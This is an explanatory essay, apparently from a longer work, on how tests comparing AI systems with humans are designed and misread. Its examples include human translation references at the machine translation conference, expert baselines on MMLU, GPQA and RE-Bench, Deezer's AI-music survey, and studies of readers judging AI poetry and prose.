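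The count of six also depends on how the organisers form groups. They sort the entries by average score and start a new group only where no entry above the line is statistically tied with one below it. The English to Chinese reference was therefore in the second group even though ten systems had higher average scores. The English to Maasai reference missed the top group because it scored 9.6 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.8. The judges found almost nothing acceptable in either translation, and they agreed poorly with each other (a correlation of 0.17). It makes little sense to count this result as a machine outperforming a competent translator.

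The human reference did best against the systems in Icelandic and worst in Russian. From English to Icelandic, it scored 87.5 and the best system, again Gemini, scored 77.6. (The text of the findings puts the lead at 20 points, but the results table shows about ten.) From English to Russian, the human reference scored only 70.5 and was in the third group. Nine systems had higher averages, including Gemini at 83.4.

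The machines probably account for part of the difference. Icelandic has few speakers and little text to train on, and most systems handled it badly. Anthropic's Claude 4, for instance, scored 30 points below Gemini in Icelandic (47.8) but less than eight points below it in Russian (75.9).

The Russian reference may also have been poor. The organisers had two AI models score the human references for 13 language pairs, and the Russian one came last. This is weak evidence, because the Icelandic reference came second to last even though human judges thought it was excellent. One of the two models had not been optimised for Icelandic, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that it underrated the translation.

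The judges differed too. Working translators with 3 to 25 years of experience assessed the Icelandic, while bilingual native speakers from the paid crowd of Toloka, a data-labelling company, assessed the Russian. The correlation between judges was 0.69 for Icelandic and 0.36 for Russian. Because the machines, the agencies and the judges all differed, nobody can tell from these results how much each contributed.

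### What it means to beat the reference

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, make the sweeping claim that the human reference is no longer the best translation available. They base this on results from earlier conferences that used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators classify every error and a formula converts the errors into a score. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of three in 2024.

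Three language pairs are too few to support that. In 2025 the conference used MQM for two pairs, Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean. The human reference had the best average score in both, but its lead over the best two systems in English to Korean was not significant.

In the same data, a reference's errors alone do not determine its rank, which also depends on how good the competing systems are. Annotators marked at least one error in 86% of the segments of the 2022 English to Chinese reference, which still ranked first of 13. That figure is somewhat inflated because three annotators checked each text, which gave them more chances to find errors. In the 2024 English to Spanish reference, annotators marked errors in only 19% of segments, but it ranked eighth of 15 because the best systems in that pair were close to flawless.

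When a machine beats the reference, it has beaten one translation that one agency delivered for one job. Two professional translations of the same articles can differ greatly, as the heavily edited one that Läubli and colleagues ordered for the 2018 re-test had already shown. The comparison also favours the machines, because the conference typically compares a single human translation with the best of about 18 systems. If all 19 translations were equally good on average and only chance decided their order, the human one would come first only one time in 19. To learn whether the best machine matches the best translators, the organisers would have to order several human translations of each text and compare the top-ranked human translation with the top-ranked machine translation.

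Still, flaws in the comparison do not explain every human loss to a machine. A 2025 follow-up re-examined an English-to-Serbian evaluation in which the human reference had come sixth. After noticing that the official judges had missed words that do not exist and marked correct passages as wrong, a translation researcher with experience as a translator re-marked 40 documents. The researcher also gave credit for passages that departed from the English but sounded completely natural in Serbian, which made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. The human translation moved up to about the level of the second and third best systems, but Gemini remained clearly ahead.

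The result is relevant as it stands to a customer who would otherwise have bought that Serbian translation, because the customer is choosing between a machine and an agency's ordinary work, as Microsoft was with its transcribers. A publisher who can afford an excellent translator and an editor learns much less from it.

### Human scores on benchmarks

Benchmarks with an answer key usually report human performance as a single number. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) showed that some of these numbers, including SuperGLUE's, were poorly supported. Such a number can change a lot depending on which people are tested.

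MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to physics, has two figures for human performance. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), who published it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, found that crowd workers without special training answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. They estimated expert performance at about 89.8% without testing experts, using the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile where the questions came from real examinations and an educated guess elsewhere. For several years, leading models were far above human level by the crowd workers' score and below it by the expert estimate.

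Highly educated people can produce different baselines depending on their field. GPQA is a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry by Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023). People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Equally educated people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour per question and could search the web.

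In 2024 OpenAI recruited experts to answer the 198 questions in the Diamond set, the hardest part of GPQA. They scored 69.7%. OpenAI's model o1 scored about 77%, and the company announced that o1 had surpassed human experts. GPQA had reported about 81% for its own experts on the same questions, which would have put o1 below human level. But those questions were chosen partly because GPQA's experts got them right, so the 81% figure is too high, and OpenAI's new group was a fairer comparison. Later models have passed both scores.

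Researchers have since drawn up a checklist for reporting human baselines, but the HumanVQA audit found that reports almost never state how much time people had, which alone can reverse a result. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents of 2024 produced a decent solution quickly but then improved it little, whereas people needed the first hours to understand the problem. A report that gave only the two-hour result would have put the agents far above human level on work for which an expert would normally have at least a full day.

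## How the human and machine samples are chosen: the case of music

Two teams can agree on whose work the machine has to match and still reach opposite verdicts if they choose different human works and machine outputs for the test. In music, both can vary widely. A generator such as Suno, which turns a short written description into a finished recording, can produce as many versions of a song as its user is willing to request, and human songs range from chart hits to obscure demos. A tester who wants a tie can compare the machine's best song with an amateur's average one, while a tester who wants the human to win can compare an average machine song with a hit. Most testers don't favor either result, but they still have to choose which songs to compare.

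### Three rock tracks and the 97% headline

In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer announced that 97% of people can't tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music. It had commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries (Deezer, 2025). Each person heard three tracks, two generated by AI and one made by humans, and had to decide which were entirely AI-generated. All three were rock, and the human-made one was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

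A listener who got any one of the three tracks wrong failed the whole test, as O'Brien explained in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* for The Verge. The 97% who supposedly can't tell the difference therefore include anyone who labelled two of the three correctly.

A listener who guesses by tossing a coin for each track has a one in eight chance of getting all three right (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%). Among 9,000 such listeners, about 1,125 would do so. Only about 270 of Deezer's listeners did, which is far too few to be chance, so an inability to hear the difference doesn't fully explain the result.

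One possibility is that listeners heard no difference but assumed that most music is human. If a listener says "AI" with probability a, whatever the track, the chance of labelling two AI tracks and one human track correctly is

a × a × (1 − a)

This comes to 3% when a is about 0.19. So 9,000 people who can't hear any difference and call about one track in five AI would produce Deezer's figure.

A single track may also have fooled nearly everyone. If listeners were right 60% of the time on each of two tracks and 8% of the time on the third, about 3% would get all three right. Deezer's announcement doesn't give results for individual tracks, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

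O'Brien obtained the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. One person got all three right, and 43% of the individual answers were correct. Several people said one song was so obviously AI that it had to be a trap, so they answered that it was real. They had heard the difference but would still have failed Deezer's test. Interrogators misread GPT-4.5 in a similar way in Jones and Bergen's test. Ten people are too few to establish a rate, but their answers show one way listeners can score below chance.

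News reports then described the task differently. The Independent wrote that 97% had failed to pick the human-made music. Guessing would succeed at that task one time in three, so a 3% success rate would be even stranger. TRT World's *Humans no longer able to distinguish AI-generated music from human-made tracks* (2025) extended the result in its headline to people and music in general. In 2026, BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* still reported that only 3% of listeners could tell the difference.

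Even with a fairer pass mark, the test could not support such a general statement. Asking 9,000 people gives a precise estimate of how the public reacts to these three recordings but reveals very little about other songs. Graham and colleagues had made the same complaint about Microsoft's translation test. Deezer used only one human recording, which was 55 years old. Its sound may have struck some listeners as authentic and others as suspicious, and a different human song could have produced a very different headline result.

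### Picking the best of many outputs

Suppose listeners score songs from 0 to 100. Human songs average 60 and machine songs average 50, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A randomly chosen machine song then beats a randomly chosen human song 24% of the time. If someone generates five machine songs and submits only the best, that song beats a randomly chosen human song 55% of the time. The best of ten wins 68% of the time, even though the machine is no better than before.

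The gain depends on who chooses. Someone who can't recognize the best of ten songs might as well pick at random, so the test partly measures how well that person judges music.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Grötschla and colleagues that compared songs by independent artists with AI songs. Grötschla's team extracted tags describing each human song, used them to generate matching AI songs, and curated the results by hand. Listeners generally preferred the AI songs. The matching made the comparison fairer, but the curation probably favoured the AI songs, and independent artists are a less demanding standard than musicians with a studio and a producer.

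Choosing machine samples at random prevents researchers from picking the best ones. For *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) wrote 38 descriptions of songs and gave each to two generators, Suno and Stable Audio. Suno returned two versions each time, and the researchers kept one at random. Some of the 178 listeners, who believed they were hearing a mixture of human and AI music, rated each excerpt from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human). Suno's music averaged 3.64, close to the middle of the scale, and Stable Audio's averaged 2.88, so a study that tested only one generator would have reached a different conclusion about "AI music" depending on which it chose. The ratings can't establish parity for either generator because the excerpts included no human songs, which might have averaged 3.7 or 5.5.

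Whether a test should use a machine's first attempt depends on the claim being tested. Musicians drop songs from albums and record several takes of the ones they keep, so comparing a released song with an unfiltered output puts the machine at a disadvantage. If the claim is about what a person with a generator can publish, choosing among versions is part of the process, and the tester should report how many versions there were and who chose. If the claim is about what the generator produces by itself, the tester should choose outputs at random.

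A random AI upload is a poor stand-in for the AI music that people hear, because listeners also select what they play. In November 2025, Deezer reported that fully AI-generated tracks made up 34% of its daily uploads but only about 0.5% of its streams, and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent.

Deezer's next survey, a year later, offers better evidence than the three-track test that some AI songs go unnoticed in ordinary life. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users don't think they have any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data show that 57% of people do. If both figures described the same people, at least 31% would have such music without believing so. However, this evidence covers only songs already in someone's playlist, and people who aren't looking for AI music may miss differences that they would hear if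 asked.

### Random pairs and similar pairs

Figueiredo and colleagues tested whether the way songs are paired changes the result. They collected AI songs that users had posted to a Reddit forum for Suno between July 2023 and February 2025. The human songs came from Jamendo, a site for independent artists, and were collected in 2019, before Suno existed.

For the random pairs, they drew one AI song and one human song from each of five genres (pop, rock, hip-hop, electronic and metal) and paired AI songs with human songs at random, so a listener might hear AI metal against human pop. For the similar pairs, they used a program that represents the sound of a recording as a list of numbers, and looked for AI and human songs of the same genre whose numbers nearly matched. Fewer than 2.5% of the possible pairs were close enough. From these they chose the ten most similar that met their requirements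 for length and language.

Each participant heard two random pairs and two similar pairs in shuffled order, without titles. For each pair, they could answer that the first song was AI, that the second was, that both or neither were, or that they couldn't say. A fifth pair, included as an attention check, consisted of the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song whose lyrics said that no human had made it. Of the 653 people who logged in, 337 recognized the Beethoven and answered correctly. Figueiredo and colleagues then removed 29 who knew any of the other songs, leaving 308 listeners and 1,232 answers.

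| Pairs | Correct, all songs | Correct, songs with lyrics |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 53% |
| Similar | 66% | 75% |

The results for random pairs were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, while those for similar pairs were clearly better, even though similar songs might be expected to be harder to tell apart. Two random songs differ mostly in genre, which is not a reliable sign of who made them. Earlier research by Shank and colleagues, cited by Stammer and colleagues, found that listeners are more likely to attribute electronic music to AI. Listeners who do this will be right when the electronic song in a random pair is AI-generated and wrong when it is human-made, so over many pairs their right and wrong answers cancel out. When both songs are electronic, they have to rely on other differences.

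Participants left 317 comments, which three researchers sorted by topic. Vocals and lyrics came up most often. One participant trusted a singer because "I could hear the air in the microphone", and another noticed noise at the end of each word. Others mentioned poor audio quality or the use of stereo. Comments about vocals, sound and technical quality accompanied correct answers more often than wrong ones.

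A test that compares mismatched songs can therefore miss a real ability to detect AI music. Figueiredo and colleagues also claim that similarity causes the improvement, but their evidence for this is weaker. They drew the songs for the two sets separately, so the AI songs in the similar pairs may simply have been easier to recognize. When they fitted a statistical model that allowed each pair its own level of difficulty, the advantage of similar pairs was about as large as in a simpler model, but its p-value rose from 0.0005 to 0.10. The simpler model treats the 1,232 answers as independent, although they concern only ten similar pairs and ten songs in random combinations.

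The percentages in the table also leave out the 43% of answers in which the listener said "both", "neither" or "can't say" instead of naming one song as AI. All of these were wrong, because every pair contained exactly one AI song. Across all answers, listeners were right 34% of the time. If Figueiredo and colleagues had used Deezer's rule and failed anyone who missed a single pair, only about 1% of listeners would have passed, assuming that answers to different pairs were independent. They could then have announced that 99% of people can't recognize AI music, even though the same listeners were right two times in three when they named one song in a pair of similar songs.

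Figueiredo and colleagues describe their AI songs as uncurated because no researcher made or picked them. But the Reddit users who posted the songs had presumably generated others that they didn't post, so the sample still reflects an unknown amount of selection for the best songs. The results also reflect the generators of that period. Scientific American noted that a more advanced version of Suno was available by the time the study appeared.

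### Familiar works and short clips

Judges in a test should not already know the human works. A listener who recognizes a song can identify it as human without comparing it to the machine's, and a few such listeners can make the machine's music look easier to spot than it is. Figueiredo and colleagues asked listeners whether they knew the songs and excluded those who did. Most testers instead choose obscure works, but obscure songs are often obscure because they aren't very good, so a tie with them doesn't show that the machine matches music people would pay for. Testers of AI poetry face the same choice between famous poems and forgotten ones. Commissioning new songs from established musicians would solve both problems but would be expensive.

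A test against a famous composer needs particular care. In an experiment in *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026), listeners heard one sample by Beethoven and one by a machine and tried to identify the human one. Of 20 listeners with at least 11 years of musical education, nine chose Beethoven, nine chose the machine and two were unsure. The paper concludes that the model's music is indistinguishable from Beethoven's, even to experts.

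An even split among the 18 people who chose is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 74%. Even 2,000 musicians would not have been enough to support the conclusion, because they would all have judged the same two samples. The Beethoven passage may be unusually plain for him, or the machine passage unusually good for the model. Drawing conclusions about the composer and the model would have required many passages from each, chosen by a rule that doesn't favour either side.

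*YuE2* (2026), which presents a new song generator, reports a listening test with 62 experts who had conservatory training or a background in audio research. They made 3,602 evaluations covering 192 prompts, in randomized order and without knowing which system had produced each song. Because they compared AI systems only with each other, their preferences can show which generator is best, but not whether any of them has reached the human level.

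The listeners in that study had to hear at least 30 seconds of each song, and Stammer and colleagues cut Suno's music to between 45 and 60 seconds. Short clips save time and let each listener judge more items, but listeners don't hear faults that take longer to develop. In a study of Irish folk music that Stammer and colleagues describe, participants recognized AI tunes mainly by excessive repetition, rigid structure and odd progressions. Repetition may take several minutes to become tedious. Judging translations one sentence at a time similarly hid the changing names in Microsoft's news articles.

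Listeners given whole songs may not play them to the end. The songs in *Echoes of Humanity* lasted between one and a half and four minutes, so playing a pair in full took three to eight minutes. Listeners spent an average of 2.98 minutes on each pair, including the time to answer, so many must have stopped early. Those who spent longer were right somewhat more often, but the p-value was 0.06, and people who find the task easier may also listen longer because they enjoy it.

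### Keeping only the hardest texts

Easy material can also produce a tie. If two translators receive only the sentence "The meeting starts at nine", both will translate it perfectly, and the test can't show which is better. The Microsoft test was similarly made easier for the machine by using news that had already been translated once. By 2024, the texts at the Conference on Machine Translation had generally become too easy. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* that the best system in each language almost always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100.

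For 2025 the organizers therefore adopted difficulty sampling, in which a program predicts which texts are hard to translate and the organizers keep the hardest. The program, Sentinel-src-25, is a neural network trained on earlier texts and the scores people gave their translations. It learns to predict the score from the source text alone. An earlier version of the program rated "City get a nice easy draw at home." among the hardest sentences. A translator has to know that City is a football team and that the draw decides whom it will play. The single word "Washington" was among the easiest texts.

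Kocmi and colleagues had the program rate the difficulty of each paragraph, averaged the ratings for each document and kept the most difficult documents. They then read these and removed any that were hard only because they were garbled. For speech, sampling discarded 90% of the video clips and the manual check discarded about two thirds of the rest, leaving roughly one in 30. Human judges then assessed only the half of the resulting test set that the systems had translated most differently from one another.

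The predictions are only moderately accurate. Proietti and colleagues measured how well different methods rank texts by difficulty, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The 2024 version of the program scored 0.18, and counting the words in a text scored 0.12. The best possible score for a method that knows neither the translator nor the target language was 0.22, because a text that is hard for one translator is often easy for another.

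Proietti and colleagues measured whether the same texts were difficult for different translators. The correlations in difficulty ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 among four AI systems, and from 0.11 to 0.14 between those systems and human translators. Texts that are hard for one machine thus tend to be hard for other machines and, to a somewhat lesser extent, for people. If organizers choose texts because they are likely to be hard for machines, machine scores should fall further than human scores.

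For this reason, the 2025 test probably favoured the human translators slightly. That makes it more impressive that Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat them in 10 language pairs, although some of the human translations may have been poor. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the correlations are all low and Proietti and colleagues had only one human translator for each language. The test may also have favoured newer Gemini models over other systems, since an older Gemini model had less trouble than other systems with the texts that the program rates as hard, but Proietti and colleagues could not rule out that the older model's result was due to chance.

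Scores from such a test understate how well machines handle everyday work. The 2025 results give some idea of the effect, because the organizers had too little fiction to select it by difficulty, and fiction scored highest. From English to Estonian, for instance, the best system scored 96.8 on fiction, 83.0 on news and 71.0 on speech. Sampling can't explain all of the gap, because the speech came with automatic transcripts that contained errors, and judges who look for errors may overlook dull prose in fiction. The English fiction was also just two chapters of one amateur story, which is too little to conclude that literature is easy for machines to translate.

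A hypothetical translation agency shows how both kinds of selection mislead. Of every 100 letters it receives, 90 are routine, and on these its translators and a machine both average 95 points. On the 10 difficult letters, the translators average 80 and the machine 60. A test with only routine letters would show a tie, and one with only difficult letters would show a 20-point gap. A random sample of the agency's mail would put the translators ahead by 93.5 to 91.5. The two-point difference is the relevant one for a customer with ordinary mail, but the 20-point difference may matter more if the difficult letters are contracts. To learn both figures, the agency has to score the two kinds of letter separately and count how often each arrives.

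## Who judges: lay readers, experts and practised readers of AI text

Only five people were involved when professional translators and bilingual researchers disagreed about Microsoft's translation system, so the disagreement could have been a matter of personal taste. Studies of stories, poems and articles have compared much larger groups of readers, and they suggest that "expert" covers three different advantages. A judge may have skill in the craft, may know from experience what AI text looks like, or may read more carefully because the job pays well or someone checks the work. The first two don't always occur together. A skilled poet may never have used a chatbot, and an office worker who edits a chatbot's drafts all day may know AI text well without being a skilled writer.

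### Crowd workers in 2021

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave 780 Mechanical Turk workers five short texts each and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes. People wrote about half of them, and two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and its much larger successor GPT-3, generated the rest. Workers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

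The workers' comments help explain the second figure. Nearly half of the reasons they gave concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only a quarter concerned content. "Usually AI has terrible grammer," one wrote, but GPT-3 seldom made such errors. Because the workers underestimated GPT-3, they judged about two thirds of the texts to be written by people. They were also about as confident as the workers who judged GPT-2.

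Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of brief training on new groups of workers. Written instructions to look for repetition and false facts, and to distrust grammar as a clue, brought accuracy to 52%. Three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation, brought it to 55%. Showing human-written and machine-written practice texts side by side brought it to 53%. Only the second method made a statistically significant difference, and only when the researchers pooled stories, news and recipes. Practice doubled the share of workers' reasons that concerned content, but three examples were evidently too few to teach them what to look for in it.

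Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked crowd workers and English teachers to rate the quality of story fragments rather than judge who wrote them. The fragments, written by Reddit users or generated by a version of GPT-2, were up to 150 words long and were rated from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance and enjoyment. The teachers rated the human stories higher. Crowd workers who saw one story at a time gave both kinds similar scores, but those who saw a human and a machine story side by side also rated the human ones higher. This suggests that crowd workers could see the difference but, without a comparison, lacked a standard for how good a story had to be to earn a 4.

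Side-by-side display helped much more here than in Clark's study, probably because the workers there saw pairs only during training and then went back to judging single texts. They also judged text from a stronger model.

Many of the workers hardly read the stories. Each rating paid 20 cents, and on average 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. One worker's median was 13 seconds, but Amazon recorded an average of six minutes for that person because its clock keeps running when someone opens several tasks at once. All of these workers had good records on the platform, so screening by reputation did not prevent this.

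Carelessness of this kind can change a study's verdict. Karpinska and colleagues had new groups of workers rate the same 200 human stories on three different days. The average enjoyment score was 3.37 on the first day and 3.73 on the second. If the second group had given those scores to machine stories, a researcher could have reported that the machine wrote more enjoyable fiction than people. Removing the fast workers from the second day's data raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33.

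Careful reading also has limits. The teachers spent longer on the machine's stories than on the human ones, and agreed with each other less about them. Still, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, noted that some researchers had responded to better machine text by replacing crowd workers with English teachers or with raters they trained in person.

### Poems that were easier to read

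The best-known result with lay readers concerns poetry. For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, published in 2024, Porter and Machery chose ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky (born 1978). They took five fairly short poems by each from an online database, excluding each poet's ten most popular. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 to "write a short poem in the style of" each poet and kept the first five results rather than picking the best.

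A study assigned each of 1,634 American readers to one poet. The readers saw five of the poet's poems and five AI imitations in random order, and said whether a person or AI had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time. That is only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, but over 16,340 answers the difference is far too large to be chance. The five poems that readers least often attributed to a person were all by real poets.

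In a second experiment, 696 other readers rated ten of the poems, five by AI and five by human poets, on 14 qualities using seven-point scales. The AI poems averaged about one point higher for overall quality, and every AI poem scored higher than every human one. Originality was the only quality on which the AI poems had no significant lead.

Porter and Machery offer one explanation for both results. People who rarely read poetry find the AI poems easier to follow and therefore like them more. They also expect to like human poems more than AI poems, so they take their enjoyment as a sign that a person wrote the poem. When explaining their answers, readers complained 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense and 29 times that an AI poem didn't. Readers were no longer more likely to attribute the AI poems to people once a statistical model accounted for how highly they had rated each poem.

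The explanation is plausible, but cause and effect could be reversed in that last piece of evidence. Readers may rate a poem more generously because they have already decided that a person wrote it, and Porter and Machery themselves found that the label "AI" lowers ratings.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to the word "indistinguishable" because nearly all the imitations use the same few forms. His rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The rule classifies about 88% of the poems correctly, and most of the human poems it misclassifies are Shakespeare's sonnets. Davis devised it after looking at the poems, which inflates its accuracy. But it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in a 1987 anthology,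 so it does not depend on the particular human poems in the experiment.

Porter and Machery's readers did not tell the AI poems from the human ones, although the two are fairly easy to distinguish. Rhyme was the clearest sign, since every line rhymed in 89% of the AI poems and only 40% of the human ones, but there was weak evidence that readers took consistent rhyme as a sign of a human author.

Davis thinks readers would score very high if they first saw five labelled examples of each kind. Practice helped readers only a little in Clark's experiment, which is a reason to doubt this, although a rhyme scheme is much easier to spot than the differences between a machine's recipe and a person's.

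Davis also criticized the choice of poems. One of the "Chaucer" imitations is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing, so the test marked readers wrong for correctly attributing it to a person. One poem in a hundred hardly affects the result. The choice of poets matters more, because most of them did not write for a mass audience, and four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English. Davis suspects that Longfellow, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker would have done better. If so, the ratings show a preference for easy over difficult verse, which may have little to do with AI. He cites an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students poems without the poets' names. Some students praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes and disliked a sonnet by John Donne.

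Porter and Machery found that readers with more experience of poetry were no better at spotting the AI poems. However, their sample contained few such readers, since 90% read poetry a few times a year or less. Experience with human poets such as Chaucer also doesn't teach readers what ChatGPT's poems look like.

### Readers who work with AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for people with that second kind of experience. They hired five freelancers to judge whether each of 60 nonfiction articles was written by a human or by AI. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other half, given the title, subtitle and approximate length of each human article. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used AI for writing, and they did little better than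 guessing. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right.

Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with a similar background, who did about as well. All five then judged four further sets of 60 articles, which included text by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by o1-Pro, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

| Reader | AI articles recognized as AI | Human articles mistaken for AI |
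|---|---|---|
| Frequent user 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Frequent user 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| Frequent user 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| Frequent user 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| Frequent user 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote of the five | 99.3% | 0% |
| Average of the four other readers (first 60 articles only) | 56.7% | about 52% |

The majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles. The first reader was chosen for a high score on the first 60, so the results on that set are slightly too favourable, but the other 240 were new to everyone. Individual readers were less reliable than the vote, with between 79% and 96% accuracy overall. The panel did so well partly because its members noticed different things. One paid attention to names (more than 60% of the GPT-4o articles mention an Emily or a Sarah), and another looked for quotations in which every speaker sounds the same.

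Vocabulary came up in 53% of the panel's explanations. These readers knew particular words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word. Sentence structure came up in 36%, with the panel citing lists of exactly three items and the pattern "it's not just this, it's this". Inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, while frequent users knew that the reverse is true.

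For the last 60 articles, Russell and colleagues paid the panel to write down the clues it used and then instructed o1-Pro to avoid them. The majority vote was still right every time. But reader 3, who relied on slang and contractions as signs of a human author, recognized only 17% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of those written to avoid the clues. Familiarity with one generation of models can therefore mislead a judge about the next, and the panel's success in early 2025 doesn't show that the same people would recognize the models of late 2026.

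All nine readers were freelancers who were paid $2 per article and had to justify every answer in a paragraph, so differences in pay or supervision can't explain the gap between the groups. Writing skill might explain it, because the frequent users used AI for work such as editing, copywriting and fiction, and may already have been better judges of prose. To separate writing skill from experience with AI text, a researcher could recruit professional editors and people in other jobs, with half of each group regularly working with AI text, and give everyone the same articles at the same pay. Some indirect evidence suggests that knowledge of a subject matters little. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, experts in medicine and in the humanities could both identify ChatGPT's essays, and they relied largely on style.

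Russell and colleagues did not ask which articles were better, so readers might still be just as happy with the AI versions.

### Trained writers and general readers

Studies in which readers judge which text is better have produced contradictory results. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalysed five collections of stories that people had rated in earlier studies. Business students preferred the AI's text in 57.6% of comparisons, literature students in 23%, and two groups of critics and other literary experts in 13.1% and 2.2%.

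The texts changed along with the readers, so expertise may not fully explain the apparent steady decline in preference for AI text. The business students compared film synopses by a small language model with synopses by average writers. The experts, who chose AI only 2.2% of the time, compared it with stories from *The New Yorker*, which business students might have preferred too.

Marco and colleagues estimate which features of a text predict each reader's ratings, and find that readers fall into two groups. Lay readers mostly respond to vocabulary, sentence structure and ease of reading, while experts respond more to the variety of themes and how emotion changes through a story. Literature students are split between the two groups. This suggests that lay readers and experts judge stories differently, but each reader's profile is based on the stories that reader rated, so apparent differences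 between readers could come from differences between the collections of stories they rated.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, avoided the problem by giving both groups the same texts. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's (MFA) programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 famous authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content.

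In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, that is, trained the finished model further. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors and trained it on that author's complete works, except for the passages that the writers and the model had to recreate.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. For each pair, the judges chose either the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style.

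Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme than they were. Their ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. Since one of the two must win, this is the square of the ordinary odds:

OR = (p / (1 − p))²

Here p is the share of comparisons that the AI passage wins. The trained writers' odds ratio for the quality of prompted AI text was 0.13, which the paper describes as an eightfold preference for human writing. This means they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, so the human passage won nearly three times as often. The first two rows below convert the paper's odds ratios in this way, and the last two use the win rates it reports directly.

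| AI text and question | Trained writers who chose AI | General readers who chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |

With prompting alone, general readers and trained writers disagreed about which text was better written. A company that tested only general readers could claim that AI writes better than trained writers, and a critic who tested only trained writers could claim the opposite from the same passages. Fine-tuning led the trained writers to prefer the AI text too. It also narrowed the gap between the groups on quality from about 30 percentage points to 12, which is still statistically significant.

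Inattention probably doesn't explain the general readers' choices. They earned about $15 an hour and had to give written reasons, and the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. These readers agreed poorly with each other, with kappa values of 0.08 to 0.26, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 among the trained writers. But a low kappa doesn't mean they chose at random. If every reader picked the AI passage in 80% of pairs and their exceptions were unrelated, kappa would be about zero despite a strong shared preference.

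The trained writers seem to have disliked the prompted text partly for stylistic habits typical of AI. The more confidently a software detector identified a passage as AI, the less often they chose it, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of this effect. General readers did not mark down such passages. The detector missed nearly all the passages from fine-tuned models, and clichés no longer had a measurable effect. Trained writers' objections to AI text can therefore depend on stylistic features that fine-tuning removes.

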